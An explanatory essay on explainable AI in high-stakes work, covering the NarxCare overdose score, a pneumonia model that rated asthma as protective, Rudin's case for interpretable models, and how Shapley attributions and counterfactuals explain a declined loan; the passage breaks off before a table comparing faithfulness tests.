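# Explainable AI and Sociotechnical Design: The Case for Transparent AI Decisions in High-Stakes Work

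## Why people want AI decisions explained

Explainable AI is a field of research and design that aims to let people understand why an AI system gave an output. Demand for it is strongest in high-stakes work such as diagnosis, lending, welfare and child protection, where a wrong decision can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income or family. Sociotechnical design, an older tradition, addresses the same problem by focusing on the workplace. Its advocates hold that designers should shape a technology and the organisation around it together, because a flaw in either can spoil the other.

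A case from American medicine shows what people on different sides of an AI system would want to know. US states keep registers of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and a commercial product called NarxCare turns those records into risk scores for doctors and pharmacists. A journalist who covered NarxCare for *Wired* in 2021 later described one patient in an article collected by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. She was being treated for endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. Hospital staff stopped her opioids, and her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient because of a high score. She had no drug problem, but the register listed prescriptions for her two sick dogs under her name, which seems to have made her look like someone going from doctor to doctor for drugs.

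The gynaecologist needed to know which prescriptions had raised the score, and what share of patients with scores that high don't misuse drugs. The woman needed to know that the dogs' medicines had raised her score, and who could correct the record. The company that produced the score needed to know that it included animals' prescriptions.

Little of this was available. NarxCare uses machine learning to produce its Overdose Risk Score, and only the company, then called Appriss, knew exactly how, according to the 2021 *Wired* report, which is also in the AI Incident Database. Two years later, KFF Health News reported in *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* that the company, by then called Bamboo Health, would not share the formula or address questions about the score's accuracy, though it said it keeps validating the algorithm. *Dosing Discrimination*,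 a law review article on these scores, notes that trade secrecy protects the models and objects to several of their known risk indicators, including a history of sexual trauma and the distance a patient travels for treatment. We cannot tell from one patient's story how often such mistakes happen, and the score may be quite accurate on average, but that does not help the patients it misjudges.

### The terms

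An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how its inputs produce its output. An interpretable overdose score, for example, might be a table that assigns points for each prescriber and each pharmacy, which are then added up. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterward. If the score came from a model too complicated to read, such a method might report that the number of prescribers contributed most. That report is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually produced the score, and it can be clear and plausible without being faithful. This problem hardly arises with the table of points, because the reader is looking at the model itself.

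A justification gives reasons that show a decision is right or lawful, whether or not they describe how the model reached its output. A clinic might say that it does not treat patients who obtain opioids from several doctors at once. That would justify the dismissal, if the facts were true, but it would not explain the score. Miller (2017) makes the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. However, in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably.

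Even the table of points would not have been enough to help the woman with the dogs. Her gynaecologist would have seen from it that having several prescribers raised the score, but would have had to read the entries underneath to learn that some of the patients were animals.

A sociotechnical system is the people, tasks, rules and technology involved in work, considered as a whole. In this case, it includes the score, the register, the way pharmacies enter a pet's medicine, the clinic's rule for dismissing patients and the lack of anyone to complain to. Joint optimisation, an idea that grew out of studies of British coal mines, means designing the technical and social parts of work together instead of fitting people to a finished machine. A designer using this approach might leave the model unchanged and require a conversation with the patient before anyone acts on a high score.

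### Four reasons for transparency

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, popularised the abbreviation XAI through a programme of that name, which it presented to prospective contractors in August 2016 and launched in May 2017. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that the programme aimed to create AI that end users can understand and appropriately trust. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso had already used the name in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004) for a US Army training game in which players could question computer-controlled soldiers about their behaviour. They traced the idea to medical programs of the 1970s such as Mycin, whose developers found that doctors would not accept a diagnosis without an explanation.

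Doctors who refuse to accept an AI's diagnosis without an explanation may have several reasons. Four arguments for transparency recur, and each depends on premises that can be false.

One argument for explaining AI decisions is that transparency lets people find errors. It assumes that a model makes mistakes its average accuracy hides, that a faithful explanation reveals them, and that whoever sees a mistake has the knowledge to recognise it and the time and authority to act. The argument would be much weaker if people who see explanations caught no more mistakes than people who see only the model's output, or if routine testing against outcomes found the same mistakes sooner. Some early evidence comes from DARPA's own user studies, which had 12,700 participants in all. In a DARPA briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, and *Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, Turek (2021) reported that explanations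 helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. However, they helped only when the task was hard enough, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the briefing gives no effect sizes for these findings and about 10,800 of the participants worked unsupervised, in conditions very different from those of a busy clinic.

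The argument from trust has a different aim: users should believe the system when it is reliable and doubt it when it is not. Researchers call this calibrated trust. Here the premises are that reliability varies from case to case, that the bare output does not reveal the variation, that an explanation does, and that users read the signs correctly. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the briefing that introduced the DARPA programme, listed six questions a user should be able to answer, and half of them concern this argument: when the system succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it. (The others were why it did something, why not something else, and how to correct an error.)

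The argument from trust would be weaker if explanations made people follow AI advice more often whether it was right or wrong, since that would increase over-reliance (following AI advice when it is wrong). It would also be weaker if a plain statement of the system's accuracy worked just as well. Turek reported that people prefer systems that explain themselves, but this doesn't settle the question, because people can also prefer an explanation that misleads them. Gunning and Aha recognized this problem and planned to compare full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations and a conventional system, measuring users' understanding, task performance and trust separately from their satisfaction.

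Explanations are also meant to help the person affected by a decision, who may never see the system. The argument is that anyone a decision can harm should be able to contest it, and nobody can do that without knowing what it was based on. This assumes that an explanation supplies that knowledge and that someone with the power to change the decision will listen. The woman with the dogs had an unanswerable objection and no way of knowing that she had it. It would count against the argument that explanations help people contest decisions if those who receive them won no more corrections than those who do not, or if successful appeals depended on facts the explanation never mentions. But some people hold that anyone who suffers a serious decision is owed the reasons for it, even if no appeal would ever succeed, and a low rate of successful appeals does not refute them. This view leaves open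 which reasons are owed. The woman with the dogs would not have needed an account of the model's arithmetic if someone had shown her the list of prescriptions and the clinic's rule.

The last argument is that organisations need explanations to answer for their decisions. A hospital or bank that buys an AI tool remains responsible for the decisions the tool informs, and it cannot answer for a decision without knowing its basis. Nor can it learn much from a complaint that it cannot trace to a cause. The argument would be weaker if an organisation answered well for its decisions while using models nobody can explain, through testing, records and limits on what the models may do, because that would show explanation is not necessary. It would also be weaker if an organisation harmed people for years with a rule anyone could understand, because explanation would then not be sufficient.

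Making AI decisions explainable for any of these reasons may make them less accurate. Gunning and Aha described an apparent tension between performance and explainability, with the best-performing methods often the least explainable. They drew it as a graph with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. They labelled the graph "notional". It reflects what the field believed and shouldn't be used to calculate how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in explainability.

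### What people ask when they ask why

Researchers in explainable AI have mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, according to Miller. He surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and used them to describe what people expect when one person explains something to another.

People's why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened wants to know why P happened rather than Q, where P is the fact and Q is what they expected. Miller calls Q the foil, and people often leave it unstated. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish three kinds of contrast, all of which apply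 to the overdose score. A patient could get a different answer depending on whether she asks why her score is high rather than low, why it is high when another patient with the same illness has a low one, or why it is high now when it was low last year.

Contrast also makes explaining easier. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and colleagues, draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton to argue that the explainer only needs to find the difference between the two cases, without knowing every cause of the event. If two patients differ only in the number of prescribers on record, that difference is the explanation, however many other inputs the model has. However, a program may not be able to identify which comparison the person has in mind. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions, typically those asked out of curiosity, have no implied contrast and call for the whole chain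 of causes.

People also rarely want the complete cause of an event. They expect one or two causes out of many, and cognitive biases affect which ones they pick. An explanation of an AI decision that is this selective can be true without being faithful to how the system reached the decision. For example, a company could truthfully tell a patient that her number of prescribers raised her score and leave out that paying in cash raised it too. Miller adds that probabilities persuade people less than causes do, so a statistical generalisation leaves them unsatisfied unless it comes with a causal account. Yet a doctor deciding how far to trust a score needs to know how often scores like it are wrong, and an explanation that satisfies the doctor may not include that.

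Explanation is also social. One person passes knowledge to another, usually in conversation, and fits it to what they think the other already believes. The two may want different things from the exchange. Miller observes that if a system's explanations are meant to generate trust, persuading the user could matter more than conveying the true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation might then work better. He presents this as a point about goals, but it is also a warning, because an explanation built to persuade would undermine all four reasons for having one.

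### From explanation to design

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for designing explanations based on three questions: who needs the explanation, what they need explained, and how to deliver it. It distinguishes developers, who want to debug the model; operators such as doctors and bankers, who use its output; validators such as auditors; and subjects, who are affected by a decision and want to understand or contest it. The "what" includes whether to explain a single output or the model's general behaviour, and whether the method needs access to the model's internal workings. The "how" is a choice among numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools.

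Their worked example is an imagined hospital model that predicts which heart failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days. Because the user is a clinician with little time, they choose to explain each prediction with a ranked bar chart of how much each input contributed, which takes little computation. They then criticise their design for starting from the clinician and leaving out the patient. They add that the chart may present the effects of poverty as neutral medical facts if prior admissions or access to medicines track income. This criticism is more useful than the chart, but they still start with an existing model and ask how to explain it, which is some way short of joint optimisation. The example doesn't address whether the ward has a nurse free to follow up the patients the model flags.

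This emphasis is common. Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, collected 330 design principles from 35 papers that appeared before November 2023 and sorted them by subject:

| Subject of the principles | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The explanations themselves and their content | 137 | 42% |
| Characteristics of the finished system, such as "traceable" or "interactive" | 88 | 27% |
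| Human thinking, bias and context | 54 | 16% |
| The design process | 51 | 16% |

Researchers in human-centred explainable AI have written many principles about what an explanation should contain but very few about the work it is supposed to improve. Only 13 principles dealt with understanding the context of use, of which five concerned the wider setting and three the task. Nine others concerned whether an explanation is needed at all. Hughes and colleagues propose redefining human-centred explainable AI as a design process in which explanations emerge from people's interactions with a system and are not a fixed output. Their counts measure what researchers recommend, not what works. Sorting the principles also took judgement, and an independent coder reached a kappa of 0.66, which is substantial but far from complete agreement. The imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if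 many of the principles were recoded.

Ten cases test the four reasons. A pneumonia model that doctors could read tests whether transparency exposes errors. A declined loan and a refused phone contract test whether explanations give affected people grounds to object. The loan case looks at methods for calculating explanations, and the contract case looks at European law. Experiments on reliance test the argument about trust, and studies of clinicians using diagnostic AI test the arguments about trust and finding errors. The British coal mines had no AI, but they test how much an organisation can learn about a technology by looking at the work around it. The Danish Business Authority case tests whether an organisation can answer for models it cannot explain. Child protection screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tests error-finding and trust among staff who act on a score, and also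 covers the position of the families the score describes. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients, tests the power to object and the duty to answer. Language models that write out their reasoning test whether a fluent explanation is faithful enough for anyone to find errors with it.

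## A pneumonia risk model with a readable error

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. About one patient in ten died. If a model could estimate each patient's probability of death, doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home, which would cost less and spare them the dangers of a hospital stay. According to a slide by Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, low-risk patients would take antibiotics and call if they didn't feel better.

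The most accurate models were neural networks. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On one group of patients, the neural network reached 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient characteristics, reached 0.77. The team still chose logistic regression, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the reason was asthma.

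Another method in the study produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. But doctors would have used the model before treating anyone. It would have rated asthma patients as low risk, and doctors would have sent some of them home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

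The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective without anyone knowing.

Testing the network against more outcomes from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error. The asthma patients in the test data had also gone to intensive care, so a model would have scored better by rating them as low risk. This example is the best support for the argument that transparency exposes errors, because ordinary testing would have missed this one.

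### How the readable model works

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a type of model that is readable but more flexible than logistic regression. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and included 46 characteristics for each patient, drawn from medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients at a large hospital would return within 30 days of discharge, using about 297,000 patients and 3,956 characteristics.

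| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (each tree corrects the ones before) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The two additive models did better than the unreadable ones on pneumonia, though the gaps are small enough that some may be due to chance. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the earlier one had beaten logistic regression on these patients by about 0.02. That would put it roughly level with the best readable model, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later summary of the work, describes the two as equally accurate.

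The best readable model is a generalised additive model with pairwise terms. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, with probability p, its formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the log odds, a way of writing a probability so that contributions can be added. β₀ is the baseline, which is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that gives the points to add for each value of one characteristic. In logistic regression every curve has to be a straight line, but here it can bend to fit the data. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Each fᵢⱼ gives the points to add for a combination of two characteristics, and a reader can view it as a coloured map. The method fits the single curves first and then looks for pairs that explain what the curves missed. It kept 10 of 1,035 possible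 pairs, so the whole model can be shown in 56 pictures.

The example patient is an imaginary 40-year-old with asthma who is breathing 44 times a minute. The baseline and the points for age are close to the real ones. The other numbers are made up, and we assume every other term adds nothing.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 40 | −0.25 |
| Asthma | −0.40 |
| Breathing rate of 44 | +0.50 |
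| Age and breathing rate together | +0.05 |
| Total | −2.30 |

The total converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^2.30), or about 9%. The baseline alone gives 10%, so a hospital that admitted only patients with above-average risk would send this patient home.

Anyone reading the table can see that asthma lowered the score. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways an expert can change this. The expert can delete the asthma term, which brings our patient's total to −1.90 and the risk to 13%, or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Changing the term from −0.40 to +0.40 brings the total to −1.50 and the risk to 18%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not change their average score.

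The expert has to choose the right number from medical knowledge, because the data contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to determine it. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could be worse than editing the graph. When characteristics are correlated, the remaining curves change to compensate for the missing one, so wheezing, which is also among the 46 characteristics, might then produce part of the same misleading reduction in predicted risk.

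### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The 1990s team gave up some accuracy for a model they could read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should generally rely on interpretable models, and that this often doesn't require giving up accuracy. She defines a black box as a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to understand.

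She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, and criticises the DARPA graph that Gunning and Aha labelled "notional" for not being based on data. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, structured characteristics such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples is COMPAS, a secret score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

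Readability can even raise accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but understanding the results and then correcting the data brought significant improvements. The pneumonia data give a small example. The curve for heart rate had a gap because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had coded all of those as zero, meaning normal.

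Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. Any finite dataset allows many different models that predict almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and hypothesizes that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This does not guarantee that anyone can find it. Rudin acknowledges that the search can be computationally hard and takes expert time, but she thinks that when the stakes are high, the harm from a flawed model outweighs this effort.

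She objects to post hoc explanations because they cannot be completely faithful to the black-box model. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, we could use it in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

This is a good reason to prefer a readable model when there is one, but post hoc explanations can also help find errors. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, describe a study that used them to examine networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and found that some relied on the letter marking the right side of the image. An explanation only has to be accurate enough to raise suspicion of an error, which other tests can then confirm. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate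 explanations can still improve users' working understanding of a system.

Rudin considers two possible laws. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

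Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies mood. They use both drugs because experience and trials show that the drugs work. Abgrall and colleagues add that clinicians rely on paracetamol and MRI scanners without fully understanding them. On this view, an opaque model that has proved accurate deserves the same acceptance, and a hospital that picks a less accurate model because it is readable will miss diagnoses it could have made. Some critics have called the preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out to answer that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. Doctors can also do harm because they believe they understand a disease. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would stop breast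 cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong.

The critics can also point out that the pneumonia models made no error in predicting what their data could show, which was the risk of death under the care hospitals provided at the time. Asthma patients really were at lower risk under that care. Such a model might help find patients who need more than standard care, but using it to decide who needs care at all would have been a mistake. Someone could have foreseen this without reading any model, by asking what happened to the patients between the examination and the outcome.

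I think this objection is right about where the mistake lay, but it leaves the case for readable models mostly intact. The researchers might have asked what treatment the patients had received, but a rule they could read alerted them to the problem. The neural network also had not passed the kind of test that justifies using aspirin, in which researchers give the drug to patients and see what happens. It had only predicted outcomes in old records. A trial in which doctors acted on its predictions would have been a fair test. The project hoped to run one, but with this network that could have meant sending asthma patients home. Reading the model first is an easy way to catch some of the errors that would otherwise harm people in the trial.

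The objection is stronger where a model has already gone through such trials and an interpretable model is clearly less accurate. How often interpretable models are clearly less accurate is an empirical question, and the answer has changed since Rudin wrote.

### What readability costs in accuracy now

Much of the competition in predicting from tables of data now comes from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, such a model predicts the rest without further training. These models are opaque, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which studies the internals of one family of them, notes that researchers still understand very little about how they reach a prediction.

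*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously updated comparison of methods on 51 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053. It includes the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a current version of the additive model with pairs. Each method receives an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it beats the others. A 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. The standings below come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which has the full table of 99 entries. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was than the listed method's, averaged across datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains this measure in more detail.

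| Method | Readable | Elo | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model (ranked first) | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees, tuned | No | 1,411 | 17% |
| EBM, tuned | Yes | 1,254 | 21% |
| XGBoost, boosted trees, default settings | No | 1,209 | 21% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 988 | 34% |

Each tuned entry combines several versions of a model, which makes the tuned EBM somewhat harder to read than a single EBM. A single EBM with default settings scores 1,192, just below default XGBoost.

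Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against boosted trees, which were the standard when she wrote. Tuned LightGBM should beat the EBM on about seven datasets in ten, but by a small margin. The best foundation model should beat it on about 98 in 100, and by a margin that is not trivial. The linear model shows that choosing the simplest readable form can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives one reason additive models fall behind on some data: they cannot represent patterns that depend on many characteristics at once.

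These averages may not hold for a particular hospital's patients. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared TabPFN-3, one of the new models, with boosted trees on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored higher on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828 for XGBoost) and on a heart disease dataset. But boosted trees scored higher on two large collections of intensive care records (0.819 against 0.792, and 0.792 against 0.759). TabArena also leaves out datasets where the future may differ from the past, as it may for any hospital that trains a model on last year's patients.

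Choosing a readable model takes some trial and error too. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient will die, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would do best. The study did not include opaque models, so its results do not measure the trade-off between readability and accuracy.

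Given these results, Rudin's weaker proposed law looks better than her stronger one. The stronger law would ban an unreadable model only when a readable one is equally accurate, so a company could escape the ban by showing that its model is slightly more accurate, which companies can now often do. The weaker law would require companies to report the accuracy of both models, and a hospital could then decide whether the extra accuracy is worth having. The hospital should also ask where the extra accuracy comes from, because on the pneumonia data, part of any model's accuracy came from treating asthma as protective, and correcting that error would probably have lowered the model's score.

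Some researchers are trying to avoid the choice between accuracy and transparency. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last step of tabular foundation models so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of known cases. The changed models matched the accuracy of existing ones on 55 datasets. A doctor could then see which earlier patients a prediction rests on. This would not show the asthma error the way a graph does, because the doctor would see a number of asthma patients who survived and would have to ask why.

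### Whether anyone notices

The asthma error was obvious because it contradicted what every doctor knows, but other errors are harder to spot. The 2015 model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had readable models and had already found the asthma problem, but did not recognise either of these errors. Its members were specialists looking for dangerous patterns, and they had far more time than a doctor on a ward.

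It can also be hard to tell whether an odd pattern is an error. In the 2015 model, the risk of death jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the data. The graph shows where to investigate, but explaining the jumps requires information from outside the model. Similarly, determining whether chest pain is the same kind of error as asthma would require knowing how hospitals treated patients with chest pain, and treatment is not among the 46 characteristics.

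*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can show visibly different curves, so an error that stands out in one might look unremarkable in another. Caruana and colleagues found that a smoother type of curve missed details that their own method picked up. Their readmission model is also hard to check because it has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read in full. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to a patient's risk and looking at the top few. That helps a doctor understand one patient, but a wrongly protective term, like the one for asthma, lowers the risk and so would not appear in a list of what raised it.

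Abgrall and colleagues report that clinicians seem less able to catch major errors when they use models that emphasise explainability, perhaps because of information overload. Experiments on how people rely on models have also found that readable models do not always help people spot mistakes. The pneumonia case is better evidence for having experts inspect a model before a hospital adopts it than for expecting doctors to catch its errors during a shift.

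## A declined loan and how explanations are calculated

Some lenders now score applicants with models that nobody can read the way doctors could read the pneumonia model. When such a lender refuses someone, it needs a separate calculation to explain why. Dana, an invented applicant, illustrates what the two main kinds of calculation offer someone who wants to object. She earns $40,000 a year, owes $30,000 and asks for a loan. To keep the arithmetic short, the lender's model uses only income and debt. It gives her a score of 35, which is below the pass mark of 52, so the lender refuses her.

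### Dividing up the lost points

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and are used there to divide a team's winnings among its players. A popular method called SHAP applies them to machine learning.

The calculation compares Dana with a reference applicant. Suppose the lender picks one who earns $60,000, owes $10,000 and scores 60. Let v be the model's score when the listed inputs take Dana's values and the others keep the reference applicant's.

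| Inputs with Dana's values | v |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Income | 50 |
| Debt | 55 |
| Both | 35 |

Dana scores 25 points less than the reference applicant. How many of those points are due to income depends on the order in which we change the inputs. Changing income first lowers the score by 10 points (from 60 to 50). Changing it after debt lowers the score by 20 (from 55 to 35), because in this model a low income reduces the score more when debts are high. The Shapley value is the average of the two, so income gets −15. Changing debt lowers the score by 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so debt gets −10. The two values add up to −25, the full difference between the scores.

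Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for any number of inputs:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here φⱼ is the contribution of input j, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out j. The first bracket is the group's weight, which is the share of all possible input orders in which exactly that group comes before j. The second is the change in score when j joins the group. With two inputs, each weight is 1/2. Because 20 inputs can form more than a million groups, software usually estimates φⱼ.

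Shapley values are the only way of dividing the points that has all four of these attractive properties: the contributions add up to the whole difference; inputs with the same effect get the same share; an input that never changes v gets nothing; and if a score is the sum of two models' scores, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions to those two scores.

Dana cannot learn from any of these properties how to get the loan. Her income and her debt both count against her in the attributions, but the formula does not include the pass mark, so she would get −15 and −10 whether it was 48, 52 or 58. Matching the reference applicant on either input would be enough if the pass mark was 48, but she would have to match on both if it was 58.

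### The smallest change that reverses the decision

Counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, starts from the decision instead of the score. A counterfactual is the applicant's record with the smallest change that reverses the decision. If x is Dana's record and d(x) is the decision on it, the counterfactual is the record x′ that minimises the distance ‖x − x′‖ subject to d(x′) ≠ d(x). Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that in practice most methods return a record that is close but not the closest.

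If Dana's income rises to the reference applicant's and her debt stays the same, her score is 55 and she gets the loan. If she instead acts on the attributions and spends years paying off $20,000, her debt falls to the reference applicant's, but with the same income her score is 50 and the lender refuses her again.

She doesn't need the full $20,000 rise in income either. If the score rises steadily between the values in the table, she passes at $57,000, so the counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had earned $17,000 more.

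Whether this is the smallest change depends on how we measure distance. Dana could also pass by paying off $20,000 and earning $4,000 more. That is a bigger change if every dollar counts the same, but a smaller one if a dollar of debt counts half as much as a dollar of income. Somebody at the lender, or at the company that wrote the software, has to decide how hard it is to pay off debt compared with getting a better job, and this varies from person to person.

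A counterfactual also describes a change that would alter the model's output, but that change may not alter the outcome it predicts. If Dana moved $20,000 of debt into her brother's name while still making the payments, her score would rise but she would be no better able to repay. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) raises a similar concern about intensive care. Using an explanation of a mortality model to choose which medicines to change assumes that the change would affect the patient and not just the prediction.

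### Choosing the comparison

Attribution depends heavily on the reference applicant. In the table below, the model and Dana's application stay the same, and only the person she is compared with changes.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $60,000, owes $10,000 | 60 | −15 | −10 |
| Earns $44,000, owes $10,000 | 52 | −3 | −14 |
| Earns $57,000, owes $30,000 | 52 | −17 | 0 |

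Debt is the main reason for the refusal in the second row but isn't a reason at all in the third. The rows differ because each is a correctly calculated answer to a different question. Miller similarly found that the answer to a why-question depends on which alternative the person asking has in mind.

Lenders face this choice in practice. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, have proposed using Shapley values to select the reasons a lender gives to refused applicants. Their example uses a reference applicant who is better than three quarters of applicants on every input, though their procedure allows other references. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine this proposal and argue for a reference close to the pass mark, because a refused applicant needs to know where she fell short of qualifying, not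 how she compares with someone who qualified easily.

This is sensible, but it doesn't determine which reference applicant to use for Dana, because the last two both score exactly 52. One option the Wells Fargo researchers discuss is to use the point on the pass mark closest to the refused applicant. If every dollar counts the same, that point is the third row, which is also Dana's counterfactual. Both methods then identify income as the problem, but only because the lender has already chosen how to measure distance.

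Correlated inputs cause a different problem. To calculate v, we need a score for a record in which some of the applicant's values are missing. So far we have filled the gaps from a reference applicant, but in Popoola and Sheppard's version of the formula, v is the model's average score for people who share the known values. Suppose a model uses only income and gives high earners 60 and low earners 40. Half the applicants are low earners, who all live in one district, and the high earners all live in another. For a low earner, v(none) is 50, the average for everyone. Knowing her income, her district or both lowers v to 40. The formula therefore gives −5 each to income and district, although the model doesn't use district.

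If we fill the gaps with values from a high earner in the other district, income gets −20 and district gets 0, which describes the model better. But this approach can create people who do not exist, such as a low earner living in the high earners' district. The model was not trained on anyone like that, so its score for them may mean very little.

Even a faithful attribution can name an input unrelated to repayment. Suppose people who apply in December report higher incomes because of holiday bonuses. The month doesn't predict who will repay, but a model might use it to correct the income figure. Statisticians call this suppression. An applicant who learned that the month of her application had counted against her would reasonably suspect a mistake. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained deep learning models to test the common assumption that inputs marked as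 important carry information about the outcome. They concluded that explanations depend more on how much an input stands out than on how informative it is.

### Faithfulness tests that disagree

Researchers have devised many tests of how faithful an explanation is to a model, but these tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The explanation a lender chooses may therefore depend on which test it uses.

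Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems: late payments, many recent credit checks, a short credit history and heavy use of her available credit. They measure the effects in log odds of default, so higher numbers mean greater risk. Late payments add 3 and credit checks add 2.5. The short history and heavy credit use add 4, but only when they occur together. Shapley values split that 4 evenly, giving 2 to each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and credit checks.

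But correcting the credit use alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either problem in the notice would. Even if the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Two common tests, originally designed for models that read text, disagree about this notice. Comprehensiveness replaces the named factors with reference values and measures how far the score falls. A larger fall is better, because it means the model depended on those factors. Sufficiency replaces everything except the named factors, and here a smaller fall is better, because it means those factors were enough to produce the score. Applying both to the example gives these results:

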